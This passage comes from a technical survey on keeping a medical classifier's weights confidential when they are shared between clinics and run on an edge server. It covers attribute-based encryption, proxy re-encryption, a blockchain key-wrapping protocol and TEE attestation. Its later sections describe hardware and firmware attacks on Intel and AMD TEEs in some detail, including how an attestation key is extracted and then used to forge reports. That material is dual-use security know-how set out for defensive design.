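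An operator who ignores the rules can defeat all of these methods. Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, make the same objection to any system that relies on a trusted server to store data and control access to it. Clinic A can avoid this problem by leaving only the encrypted file with the operator and applying its rules on its own key server, which must then be reachable whenever someone needs a key.

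### Attribute-based encryption

Attribute-based encryption (ABE) builds the access rule into the encryption, so no server has to enforce it. Goyal, Pandey and colleagues point out in *Attribute-Based Encryption for Fine-Grained Access Control of Encrypted Data* that with ordinary encryption, an owner can share data only coarsely, by giving someone a private key. In the version Bethencourt and colleagues designed, the owner attaches a policy to the encrypted data, and an authority gives each user a private key that reflects the user's attributes. *Buffered Asynchronous Secure Aggregation for Cross-Device Federated Learning* (2024) notes that the owner doesn't need to know who the users are.

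Suppose the classifier reads heart scans, and clinic A encrypts its data key under this policy:

(cardiology AND member hospital) OR auditor.

A's software picks a random secret s, uses it to mask the data key, and splits s according to the policy. Each side of an OR gets s itself. For an AND, the software picks two random numbers that add up to s and gives one to each side. Suppose the policy is "auditor OR (cardiology AND member hospital)", s is 6 and arithmetic is modulo 17. Then "auditor" gets 6, while "cardiology" might get 11 and "member hospital" 12, since 11 + 12 = 23, which is 6 modulo 17. Only someone whose key includes an attribute can use its share.

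This alone would not stop people from pooling their attributes. A cardiologist from a hospital outside the association could team up with an accountant from a member hospital, and together they would have both shares, 11 and 12. Bethencourt and colleagues prevent this by building a different random number r into each person's key, so that the key yields r times each share. A cardiologist at a member hospital with r = 3 gets 33 and 36, which add up to 1 modulo 17, the same as rs = 3 × 6. The mask is αs, where α is the authority's secret number. Another part of the same key yields αs + rs, so subtracting rs gives the mask.

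If the outside cardiologist has r = 3 and the accountant has r = 5, their shares add up to 33 + 60 = 93, or 8 modulo 17. The cardiologist needs 1 and the accountant needs 13, so neither can remove the mask. In the real scheme, the numbers are hundreds of bits long and appear only as exponents, so users can combine them but not read them.

Goyal and colleagues instead put the policy in the user's key and label the encrypted data with attributes. An authority could then issue B a single key that decrypts every model labelled both "heart scans" and "2026". *Attribute-Based Encryption with Non-Monotonic Access Structures* (Ostrovsky, Sahai and Waters, 2007) extends this to policies that contain NOT, so a key could also exclude models labelled "paediatric".

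The authority is a weak point because it can issue itself a key with any attributes and so read every model. The operator must therefore not be the authority. *Decentralized Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Inner-Product Functional Encryption* (2025) argues that it is often more natural for separate authorities to manage different attributes. For example, a medical board could certify cardiologists, the association its members, and a regulator the auditors. The board and the association could then open the classifier only by working together, but the regulator could still open it alone because the "auditor" attribute is sufficient.

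ABE also makes it harder to keep records. B can download the encrypted file from anywhere and open it without asking anyone, so clinic A may never learn that B has it. The encryption also cannot enforce a limit of three downloads, since a key works as often as its holder likes. ETSI's technical standard *CYBER; Attribute Based Encryption for Attribute Based Access Control* (2021) lists such limitations compared with ordinary attribute rules.

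ABE is slower than ordinary encryption, but this hardly matters for a model, because clinic A uses ABE to encrypt only the 32-byte data key. Speed matters more for sensors. *Edge Computing for IoT* (2024), a survey of access control, describes several schemes that move much of the decryption work from weak devices to edge servers.

### Attribute-based encryption for trained models

A few systems apply ABE to models, mostly for purposes other than a vault. The closest to clinic A's needs is *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025), which encrypts the neurons of a language model so that different customers can unlock different abilities. It encrypts the weights with AES and protects the AES keys with ABE. One of its sample policies, (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True), unlocks medical diagnosis. The developer encrypts and sends the model once, and changing permissions later takes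 milliseconds of computing and a few bytes of data.

Wang and colleagues treat whoever runs the model as the attacker, with full access to the machine. In their experiments, accuracy stayed below 25 per cent on tasks the customer had no permission for and fell by less than 2 per cent on permitted tasks. Accuracy at generating malicious code fell from 59 to 15 per cent. They designed the system for private clouds and office computers, but it should also work on an edge server because the protection depends only on who has the keys.

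The scheme limits what a customer can unlock, but the customer can keep anything already unlocked. The paper suggests switching abilities off when, for example, a child uses the device, but a hospital that has saved the decrypted weights could keep using those abilities. The AES mode also has no authentication tag, so clinic A would have to sign the encrypted model to protect it against tampering.

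*LATTEO* (Kumar, Panwar and colleagues, 2025) gives attributes to machines instead of people. Its edge servers combine model updates from many clients in a form of federated learning. A coordinating program gives a server the keys for the required attributes only after checking that the server is running the right software in protected hardware. Clients can encrypt to those attributes without checking the hardware themselves, which made their average wait up to 15 times shorter than with a conventional check. Clinic A could similarly write a policy that only a verified server can satisfy.

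*FL-DABE-BC* (2024) proposes attribute-based encryption (ABE) with several authorities for federated learning on small connected devices, so that no single authority controls all the keys. *Auditable Homomorphic-based Decentralized Collaborative AI with Attribute-based Differential Privacy* (2024) uses ABE to send one encrypted session key to many clients at once. But all the clients share the private key for the model itself, so the attribute policy does not determine who can read the model.

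### Proxy re-encryption

Proxy re-encryption lets the operator pass on a data key without being able to read it. Clinic A encrypts the data key for itself and gives the operator a conversion key for clinic B. The operator uses the conversion key to turn the encrypted data key into a form that clinic B can decrypt.

In the first such scheme, which Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss published in 1998, A has a private key a and B has a private key b. A encrypts the data key m as the pair (m·gᵏ, gᵃᵏ), where g is a public number and k is random. The conversion key is b/a. The operator raises the second part of the pair to this power, which gives gᵇᵏ. B uses b to recover gᵏ and divides the first part by it to get m.

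The operator never sees m, but if the operator and B collude, they can compute A's private key from b and b/a and read everything A has ever encrypted this way. Later schemes prevent this and also let A make the conversion key from B's public key alone.

The advantage is that the operator can convert the data key of each new version for B while clinic A is offline. To withdraw B's access, A tells the operator to delete the conversion key. However, a dishonest operator could keep it and continue converting the data keys of new versions for B until A changes its key pair.

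*Bilateral Privacy-Aware Proxy Re-Encryption With Traceability* (2025) combines proxy re-encryption with attribute-based encryption (ABE) to protect health records. The scheme can revoke a user's access immediately and identify whose key has leaked. It could in principle also protect a model's data key, since that too is a short piece of data.

### Smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, which makes old entries very hard to change. A smart contract is a program stored on it. All the computers run the program and have to agree on the result, so it could apply clinic A's rules without anyone having to trust the operator. *SoK: Blockchain-Based Decentralized AI* (Lui, Sun and colleagues) mentions Ocean Protocol, a marketplace that uses tokens and smart contracts to control access to encrypted datasets.

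A contract on a public blockchain cannot keep a data key secret, because everyone can read what the contract stores. Someone outside the blockchain has to hold the key and release it. The table compares the methods, assuming that the operator's server applies the first three.

| Method | Who decides | What enforces the decision | What A must trust the operator to do | How A withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
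| Access list or roles | A, and B for its own staff | Server software | Follow the list | Deletes the entry |
| Attribute rule | A, relying on whoever certifies the attributes | Server software | Follow the rule | Changes the rule |
| Capability | Whoever signs the ticket | Server software | Reject invalid tickets | Blocks the ticket or lets it expire |
| ABE | A writes the policy, authorities issue the keys | Encryption | Keep the file available | Changes the policy for new versions |
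| Proxy re-encryption | A | Encryption | Convert keys, and stop when told | Has the conversion key deleted |
| Smart contract with key wrapping | A | Encryption | Keep the file available | Leaves B out of later grants |

### A blockchain protocol from 2026

Ali and colleagues built a prototype that combines key wrapping with a smart contract. Each clinic generates a key pair for signing and for receiving keys. It also has an Ethereum wallet with separate keys for sending transactions to the blockchain.

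Clinic A encrypts the classifier with AES-GCM and signs a hash of the encrypted package. It adds the signature and its public verification key to the package and uploads everything to IPFS. The clinic then uses its wallet to register the model with the smart contract. The public record gives the IPFS address, the clinic's wallet address, the model's type, task, field and version, and any parent model it was developed from. It also contains an access policy, such as "inference only", which lets others run the model but not train it further.

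Clinic B finds the record and sends a request through its wallet. The contract stores the model's identifier, B's wallet address, B's public key and the time. Clinic A reviews the request and, if it agrees, wraps the data key for B.

For the wrapping, both clinics use a publicly known point G on an elliptic curve. B's private key is a number b, and its public key is the point bG. Clinic A picks a one-time secret number e, computes e(bG), and publishes eG. B can compute b(eG), which is the same point as e(bG), but nobody can feasibly work it out from bG and eG alone. Both clinics derive the same wrapping key from this shared point. A uses the key to encrypt the data key and posts the result on the blockchain. Ali and colleagues stress that this is not proxy re-encryption, because A does the wrapping itself.

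B unwraps the data key, downloads the package from IPFS, checks the signature and decrypts the model. To decrypt it, B also needs the IV, the starting value for AES-GCM. In the paper, A keeps the IV on its own computer, so a working system must also send it to B. This is safe because an IV need not be secret. If the policy allows further training, B can register an improved model and name A's as its parent.

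Ali and colleagues timed 30 runs with files of 20 to 100 MB. The median times were 45 milliseconds for encryption, 89 for signing, 330 for uploading to IPFS and 35 for decryption. Wrapping a data key took about 1.5 milliseconds. At that speed, clinic A could answer a million requests in 25 minutes of computing, so it would not need proxy re-encryption to save work.

Uploads would probably take longer than reported for clinics in different places. An average file took 330 milliseconds to send, or about 1.5 gigabits per second, which suggests that the computer was mainly passing the file to IPFS software on the same machine or a fast local network. The timings also leave out B's download and the wait for the blockchain to confirm each transaction.

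The blockchain charges a fee for each transaction. Ali and colleagues measured fees on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum, and Amoy, a test version of the cheaper Polygon network. The table gives the average fees in US dollars.

| Action | Sepolia | Polygon Amoy |
|---|---|---|
| Register a model | 1.64 | 0.0009 |
| Request access | 1.15 | 0.0009 |
| Grant access | 2.23 | 0.0016 |

Admitting one clinic therefore costs $3.38 on the first network and a quarter of a cent on the second. These are rough figures, each based on 5 to 41 transactions. Test coins have no value, so Ali and colleagues converted the fees at the price of the real coins. Fees on the real networks may also be higher or lower, depending on how busy the networks are.

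### Who signed, who asked and who can see it

The package supplies the key for checking its own signature, so anyone can make a package whose signature is valid. The public record lists A's wallet but not A's verification key, so B cannot tell whether the key belongs to the registered owner. The IPFS address in the record is a hash of the package, which protects B against someone swapping the package later. But an attacker who took over A's wallet could register a harmful "version 8" signed with the attacker's own key, and it would pass B's check.

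Adding the verification key to the public record would tie the key to the wallet, but would not help if the wallet were stolen. Clinic A should also give B the key directly, and B's software should accept no other key. An attacker would then need both A's wallet and A's signing key.

Clinic A has a similar problem verifying requests, since anyone can open a wallet and claim to be clinic B. Geng (2023), in *Taking Computation to Data*, combines smart contracts with decentralised identity to control access to sensitive data. In such a system, B could present a credential signed by an organisation that A trusts, such as the hospital association. Without such a credential, A has to check the public key with B by phone before wrapping any key for it.

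The ledger also reveals B's interests. Everyone can see which wallet requested which model, when, and whether the owner granted the request. Anyone who links one transaction to clinic B can identify all the others from the same wallet. A competitor could then learn that B wants help with a particular heart condition. Lui and colleagues describe this as a conflict between privacy and the ability to audit, and warn that decentralisation does not by itself make a system more secure.

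The wrapped keys stay on the ledger permanently too. B uses one key pair for all its requests, so someone who steals its private key years later could unwrap the key to every model B has received this way. B could limit the damage by generating a new key pair for each request and deleting the private key once it has the model.

### A key server instead of a blockchain

In the protocol of Ali and colleagues, clinic A decides who gets the model, and key wrapping enforces the decision. The smart contract only passes messages and keeps a record. Clinic A could run an ordinary key server instead, and the model would be just as confidential.

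Which is cheaper depends mainly on the number of requests. If a small server cost $20 a month, it would break even with the Sepolia fees at about six approvals a month and with the Polygon fees at about 8,000. For two clinics, the staff time to run either system would probably cost far more than the fees or the server.

The blockchain keeps a better audit record than an ordinary server, whose log an administrator can change. Clinic A can make such changes detectable by including in each log entry a hash of the previous one. If it regularly sends the latest hash to the other clinics, they can detect changes to older entries without seeing who requested what. The log should record refusals as well as approvals, with the exact version of the model and the person who approved the request. Neither system records what B does with the model afterwards.

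The blockchain protocol has a single point of failure, as a key server does. Clinic A keeps the data key on its own computer and has to wrap it for each new requester. If that computer is down, nobody new can get access, even though the blockchain and IPFS still work. If A loses the data key and has no backup, nobody new will ever get access to that package. A key server has an advantage here because A can run several copies of it or split its master key between organisations.

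### Withdrawing access

Suppose clinic B leaves the project in April with a copy of version 7. When clinic A releases version 8 in May, it encrypts the model with a new data key and wraps that key for every clinic except B. This keeps B from reading version 8 but doesn't affect its copy of version 7. How much B loses depends on how much better version 8 is. If version 7 is already good enough, B may be able to use it for years.

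Under Ali and colleagues' protocol, B could probably still open version 7 even if it had not downloaded the package before leaving, because the wrapped key stays on the blockchain and copies of the old package may remain on IPFS.

Withdrawing access is more complicated with ABE, because B shares the attribute "member hospital" with everyone else in the association. ETSI (2023) describes expiring keys as the standard solution. The association could issue its members new keys every month, and the policy for version 8 could require the attribute "May 2026". B's April key would not open version 8, even if someone set the server's clock back. A shorter period cuts B off sooner, but members have to collect new keys more often.

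A hospital that joins in June would have a key for June, which would not open version 8 either. Clinic A would have to re-encrypt the data key under a new policy, but could leave the 58 MB file unchanged. ETSI lists this kind of partial re-encryption as the alternative to expiring keys.

When there are only a few known requesters, it is simpler for clinic A to wrap the key for each of them, and A can leave one out without affecting the others. ABE is worthwhile when A wants to admit many hospitals it does not know and trusts someone else to certify them.

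### Licence terms after delivery

Once B has the decrypted weights, the "inference only" policy in the public record depends on B's cooperation. Ali and colleagues expect B to use such a model in a "read-only operational setting", which B sets up itself. B could also retrain the model, register the new version as its own work and leave the parent model field empty.

The policy may still help clinic A in a legal dispute, because B's wallet signed a request for a model whose public record said "inference only". A would first have to find out that B had broken the terms, and then show that the wallet belongs to B.

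Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, also warn that recipients may use a delivered model beyond the agreed scope or pass it on. They alter the model so that it works correctly only with a user's personal key and credential. But they assume that authorised users do not deliberately share these, which is one of clinic A's fears about B.

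Clinic A can enforce "inference only" by keeping the model on a server and sending B only the model's answers. *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (2026) describes such a gateway, which lets authenticated users query hosted models. On ordinary hardware, however, the server's operator could read the weights while the classifier runs.

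## Releasing keys only to verified machines

Clinic A can run its classifier on the edge server without trusting the operator if it releases the data key only to one program on one machine, not to a person. The program must run inside a TEE, and the machine must prove this before it receives the key. This also works on a server that clinic B owns. B's staff would get the classifier's answers but no readable weights, so the "inference only" terms would no longer depend on B's cooperation.

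### How a TEE keeps the operator out

A server usually runs several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor manages them, and whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor. Intel's older SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single program.

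Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that it generates and never gives to software. An operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data, and the keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down. Encryption alone would still let a hypervisor swap blocks of memory or restore old ones. SEV-SNP also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block, as Shen and Qin explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026).

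### From challenge to key

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has an architecture for remote attestation with three main roles. The attester supplies evidence about itself, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. On the edge server, the protected virtual machine is the attester. Clinic A's key server can be both verifier and relying party, or A can leave the checking to an outside service, but the operator must not be the verifier. Oesch and colleagues note that the architecture explicitly covers releasing secrets only to machines that pass the check.

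Clinic A first prepares the software that will run the classifier and computes its measurement, a hash of everything the virtual machine loads when it starts. It then adds this measurement to the key server's list of approved software.

When the virtual machine starts and requests the data key, the key server sends it a challenge, a random number that the server uses only once. Without a challenge, the operator could record the evidence from a start with unaltered software and send it again later from a machine running altered software.

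The virtual machine then creates a new key pair in its protected memory and requests an attestation report from the processor. The report contains the measurement, the versions of the processor's firmware, and a hash of the challenge and the new public key. The hardware computes the measurement itself, so altered software cannot substitute the approved version's measurement. The processor signs the report with an attestation key that the operator should not be able to read.

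The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the manufacturer's root key. It also checks for revoked certificates, outdated firmware, a wrong challenge and an unapproved measurement. If every check passes, the key server encrypts the data key with the public key from the report. Only the virtual machine that created the key pair can decrypt the data key. That machine then uses it to decrypt the classifier in protected memory and never writes the readable weights to disk.

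The firmware check depends on how the processor creates its attestation key. Shen and Qin describe AMD's method, which begins with a secret seed in the chip. For firmware version v, the processor hashes the seed 255 − v times and derives the signing key from the result. Version 8 therefore receives the seed hashed 247 times. It can hash this value once more to get version 7's value, but version 7 cannot reverse the hash to get version 8's. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore cannot sign as newer firmware, as long as the seed stays secret.

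Software with a correct measurement can still be unsafe. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of the security company OPAQUE warns that an approved program can still export the weights if it has a function for doing so. Clinic A has to look for such functions before approving the program, and again after every update, because each update changes the measurement.

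The measurement also has to cover everything that can affect the program. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer of blockchain systems, describes an attack called BadAML. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing the hardware, which can contain small programs. The operating system inside the virtual machine runs those programs with access to all the virtual machine's memory, including the protected part. If the measurement leaves out the tables, the operator can add a malicious program without changing the hash.

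Attackers can also redirect the connection after an honest machine has passed the check. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar studied attested TLS, which adds attestation to the usual protocol for encrypted connections. They tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and all of them still allowed a client to verify a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the weakness affects systems including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Encrypting the data key with the public key in the signed report offers some protection, because an attacker relaying the connection cannot read the data key without the matching private key. But the signed report does not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

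### Checking the GPU as well

If the classifier runs on a GPU, clinic A has to verify both the processor and the GPU. Otherwise a genuine protected virtual machine could pass the check and then send the weights to an ordinary GPU, whose memory the operator can read. Oesch and colleagues note that measuring the processor shows nothing about the chips attached to it.

Some recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode and can sign their own evidence. Cohere's primer describes how the processor and the GPU authenticate each other and encrypt the connection between them, which protects against devices that record its traffic. The verifier should also check that the processor's evidence and the GPU's evidence come from the same boot of the same virtual machine. Otherwise an attacker could combine evidence from a real processor with evidence from a GPU in another building.

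The encrypted connection slows large data transfers to the GPU. Zhu and colleagues' measurements of model decryption suggest a speed of about 5 GB per second. At that rate, encrypting the 58 MB classifier would take about 12 milliseconds, once at startup. A 10 MB scan would take 2 milliseconds, and a 140 GB language model about half a minute. Decryption on the other side may add a similar delay. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, only the inputs and outputs cross the connection, so encryption should slow down starting a large model more than using it.

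A classifier this small could also run on the processor alone. Clinic A would then have one fewer chip to verify, and the operator wouldn't need an expensive GPU with a confidential mode.

### Four designs from 2026

NVIDIA's reference architecture comes closest to what clinic A needs. It lets a company run a proprietary model on a customer's premises without showing the customer the weights. The model arrives encrypted, and each program that uses it runs in a small protected virtual machine. Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs on servers, can start and stop these machines but cannot read their memory. A key-release service checks the processor, the software, the policy and the GPU before providing the decryption key.

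NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* relies on each party for a different part of the system. In the example of the two clinics, A would decide which software may run, B would control which scans go in and where the answers go, and the edge company would keep the server working. The edge company can still switch the machine off. The design also doesn't protect B from a malicious virtual machine supplied by A, which could try to send B's scans elsewhere. B should therefore limit the virtual machine's network connections, and may want to have the software reviewed.

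Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted uses much the same hardware but protects the customer's prompts and responses. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks the attestation result from Intel Trust Authority, an outside verification service. It then encrypts the request with a key generated inside the TEE, so neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read it. Customers can't inspect some of the low-level firmware because it is closed source, but attestation can show that it is genuine and which version is running. In a vault, clinic B could use the same check to protect its scans while clinic A uses attestation to protect the weights.

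Microsoft's design advice, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, recommends checking that the machine is trustworthy and that the model and other files come from a trustworthy source before releasing weights or keys. Both checks are needed because an approved machine can load a tampered model, and a genuine model can run on a compromised machine. Microsoft also treats the key as a lease that the machine must renew with fresh evidence, because the machine may have been compromised since the last check.

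OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is an open standard, still in development, that puts the conditions for releasing a key in a signed file. The file identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. Both the model's owner and the custodian who runs the key service sign it. The key service accepts only a manifest registered with it in advance. Otherwise the operator could write a more permissive one, sign it with new keys and submit it with the key request.

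OPAQUE supplies 91 test cases with the standard, covering signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the origin of modified models. Its reference software passed all of them. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the tests use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the key service and the model's program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The demonstration correctly refuses an unapproved measurement, but this tests the program's logic without any protected hardware.

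OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those trials are better evidence that the protocol works with real chips. But the machines were in data centres, where the operator of an edge server could not have opened them.

The table lists what each design protects and what it leaves to other measures.

| Design | What it protects | What it leaves out |
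|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | The owner's weights and the customer's data | Physical attacks, side channels, harmful or faulty software in the virtual machine, compromised key-service administrators, shutdowns |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | The customer's prompts and responses | Attacks that need deep physical access, side channels, traffic patterns, shutdowns |
| Microsoft's guidance | Weights, keys and data | Physical tampering that measurements miss, harmful actions through permitted interfaces |
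| Weight Custody Manifest | The owner's weights | Stolen attestation keys, export functions in approved software |

### Operators who can open the case

Leaving out physical attacks is a serious gap, because clinic A is worried about an operator with physical access. Older attacks on TEEs include CLKSCREW, which broke Arm's TrustZone, and Plundervolt, which broke SGX. Both misused the processor's power controls to cause computing errors. Since 2025, researchers have found cheap ways to attack TEEs through the server's memory.

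The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them to the way server processors encrypt memory. Until the key changes, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can tell when a value repeats without decrypting it.

In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used such repetitions to steal Intel's attestation keys. To sign a message, the processor picks a secret one-time number k and calculates with it a few bits at a time. At each step, those bits determine which value the processor looks up in a small table. The researchers recorded the encrypted table as the processor wrote it to memory, then worked out k by watching which encrypted entry it read at each step.

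Anyone who knows k can calculate the signing key. In this signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the signed message and n is a publicly known number, the signing key is

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n).

The attack needs only one signature, and an attacker with the attestation key doesn't have to read clinic A's weights from memory. Recovering the weights with the same attack would be much harder, because they don't come from a short list of recognisable values.

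The attack also requires control of the server's software. Chuang and colleagues could watch only one of the server's many memory channels, so they changed the operating system to put the relevant data on that channel. This requirement would be a bigger obstacle for a burglar without administrator rights than for the operator, who has both physical access and administrator rights.

The table compares the attacks. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

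| Attack | Cost of equipment | Affected products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Reading and changing SGX memory, replaying or corrupting encrypted data |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | An attestation key in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | An Intel attestation key in about 15 minutes, and signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine |
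| DDRop (2026) | Low, according to its inventors | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Forged TDX attestation, and old data in protected virtual machines |

Before TEE.fail, a common estimate for the cost of the equipment was about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, gives an even lower figure for that device. After the server has started, flipping a switch makes the device's interposer redirect protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025).

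*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that blocks a memory update without alerting the processor. An interposer introduces an error into a write command, which makes the memory module discard the command, and suppresses the resulting alarm. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly because the processor doesn't check how recent it is. The researchers used this attack to switch a TDX virtual machine into debugging mode and forge its attestation reports.

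Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slower memory connection, which made them easier to notice. The DDRop board is small, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Like TEE.fail, the attack also requires control of the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). A technician at an unstaffed site could fit the board during an ordinary repair, and someone with administrator rights could then carry out the attack.

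### What the makers replied

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand attackers with physical access and that it had no plans to list the attacks as official vulnerabilities. It recommended an additional integrity mode to protect against redirected addresses, available on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) after the attack on DDR5 memory, which affects 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. According to the *Physical integrity* essay, AMD also considers such attacks out of scope and planned no firmware updates.

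Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the encryption method of existing processors, which is the cause of these attacks. SGX on personal computers once used encryption that changed with every write, which resisted them. The server version dropped this method, and the amount of memory it could protect rose from 512 MB to 1 TB. Clinic A's classifier would fit into 512 MB eight times over, but the clinic can't choose the older method on a new server processor.

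AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal edge chips in November 2026. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports AMD's statement that the chips protect critical information against sophisticated physical attacks. They may suit a small vault, but they don't protect the Intel and AMD processors in ordinary edge servers.

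### Attacks without opening the server

Three attacks published in 2026 don't need an interposer. The operator can carry them out with administrator rights, even if clinic A seals the server's case.

Shen and Qin extracted the secret seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They first installed old firmware with a known flaw, which let them run their own program on the chip's security processor. AMD had blocked that processor from reading the seed but had not properly protected the surrounding settings, and changing these let them recover the seed by two different methods. With the seed, an attacker can compute the attestation key for any firmware version and forge a report that makes a machine appear fully up to date.

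The researchers told AMD about the first flaw in January 2026, and AMD published a security notice in May. Clinic A should not wait for an update to fix the problem. It can refuse to release keys to any Milan processor, because a report that one is running new firmware is now weak evidence that it is.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on the table that records who owns each block of memory. A malicious hypervisor redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks succeed even though the real table was never set up. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.

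*SKYFALL* instead takes recently used data from the processor's cache. The processor uses a short hash of the address to predict where in the cache to look. An attacker can obtain pieces of protected data by choosing an address with the same hash as the data's address. AMD has registered the flaw as CVE-2026-40671. Cohere and NVIDIA both exclude side channels like this one from the attacks they say their designs stop.

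### Why a stolen attestation key defeats the check

Suppose an attacker has stolen the attestation key from a genuine Intel processor. The attacker asks clinic A's key server for the data key and receives a fresh challenge. They then use an ordinary computer to write a report containing the approved measurement, the challenge and their own public key, and sign it with the stolen key.

Every check succeeds because the signature is valid, the certificates lead to Intel, the challenge is new and the measurement is on the list. The key server then encrypts the data key for the attacker, who can read the whole classifier. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether it was made with a key inside the processor or one that somebody has extracted. Chuang and colleagues showed that this attack works with a key from a fully updated machine, and that they could present another computer's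 NVIDIA evidence as their own.

If clinic A accepts any genuine, updated Intel processor, a thief can buy one, extract its key at home and use that key to request the classifier, without access to clinic A's edge server. Revoking the stolen key would prevent further requests, but only after somebody discovers the theft, and the thief would still have any data key already obtained.

### Approving a particular server

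Clinic A can prevent this by approving individual processors. It could inspect the server before installation, record its processor's identity and reject reports from any other processor. Chuang and colleagues recommend approval lists for processors in places known to be physically secure. The attacker would then need access to the approved server itself.

If clinic A uses many servers, it needs others to vouch for them. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets the company in control of a server sign a statement about that particular processor. Without such a statement, clinic A cannot distinguish evidence from a hosting company's server from evidence from a server in an attacker's possession. The *Physical integrity* essay explains that the specification for these endorsements exists, but Intel had not yet released the tools and AMD had announced nothing equivalent. *TEE Anchor* also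 proposes endorsements by organisations, and notes that guarded data centres give better protection against interposers.

Clinic A can learn from an endorsement who has the server. This protects against an outsider who pretends to be the edge company, but not against the edge company itself. It would be safer for someone clinic A trusts to control physical access to the server. For example, the server could be kept in a locked room at clinic B if the edge company only needs remote access. Seals and an alarm on the case could also help, provided that clinic A learns of any tampering before the next key release.

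Attestation is still useful on a server that clinic A can't guard. It protects the running classifier from an operator who only looks at files and memory with ordinary tools, and from an intruder who has administrator rights but no new attack on the processor. This may be enough protection for a classifier of modest value, since a thief would have to fit an interposer or find such an attack. Clinic A should not rely on attestation for a model valuable enough to justify a few thousand dollars of equipment and some expert labour to steal it.

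### Leases and servers that go offline

Clinic A may later want to stop a server from using the classifier, perhaps because a new attack affects its processor. If the server keeps the data key indefinitely, Clinic A can only withhold the next version. A lease requires the program to renew its permission regularly. WCM requires the program to stop answering and erase the key if it can't renew in time. Siddique warns that a change of status in the demonstration program does not prove that a real system would erase the key from memory.

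The lease length determines how long the classifier can run without a connection and how long it can keep running after A withdraws permission. The figures below assume that the server renews the lease every hour.

| Length of lease | Outage it will always survive | Longest use after A withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 1 day | 23 hours | 1 day |
| 1 week | 6 days and 23 hours | 1 week |

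The guaranteed time is an hour shorter than the lease because an outage may begin just before a renewal. If clinic A's key server fails, the effect is the same as a lost connection, so short leases need more than one key server.

The program also needs a clock that the operator can't set back. Some processors give a protected virtual machine a counter that the hypervisor can't alter, which is enough to measure a lease while the machine runs. After a power cut, however, the counter doesn't show how long the machine was off.

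A restart also erases the data key, so an offline server can't start the classifier again, even if its lease had six days left. The operator could restart the server on purpose to stop the classifier, but they could already do that by unplugging the server.

The server can keep an encrypted copy of the data key on its disk so that the classifier can restart during a network outage. Some TEEs can encrypt the copy so that only the same program on the same processor can read it. A thief who takes only the disk cannot read the key. After a software update, the program has a different measurement and cannot read the copy, so it must contact clinic A for the key again. The operator should never install an update while the server is offline.

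The saved copy makes leases easier to evade. An operator could disconnect the server, save the disk at the start of a one-week lease and restore it every week. The restarted program would find a lease that appeared new. A security chip with a counter that only goes up can help, because the program can record each restart and refuse to start offline more than, say, three times. The program must check that the chip is the original, or the operator could replace it to reset the count.

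Microsoft warns that disconnected servers can't receive live policy updates or permission revocations, so they must enforce the existing rules locally. It advises postponing risky operations when the hardware can't supply acceptable evidence. For a hospital, this might mean letting the classifier keep sorting scans offline but refusing to load a new model until the connection returns.

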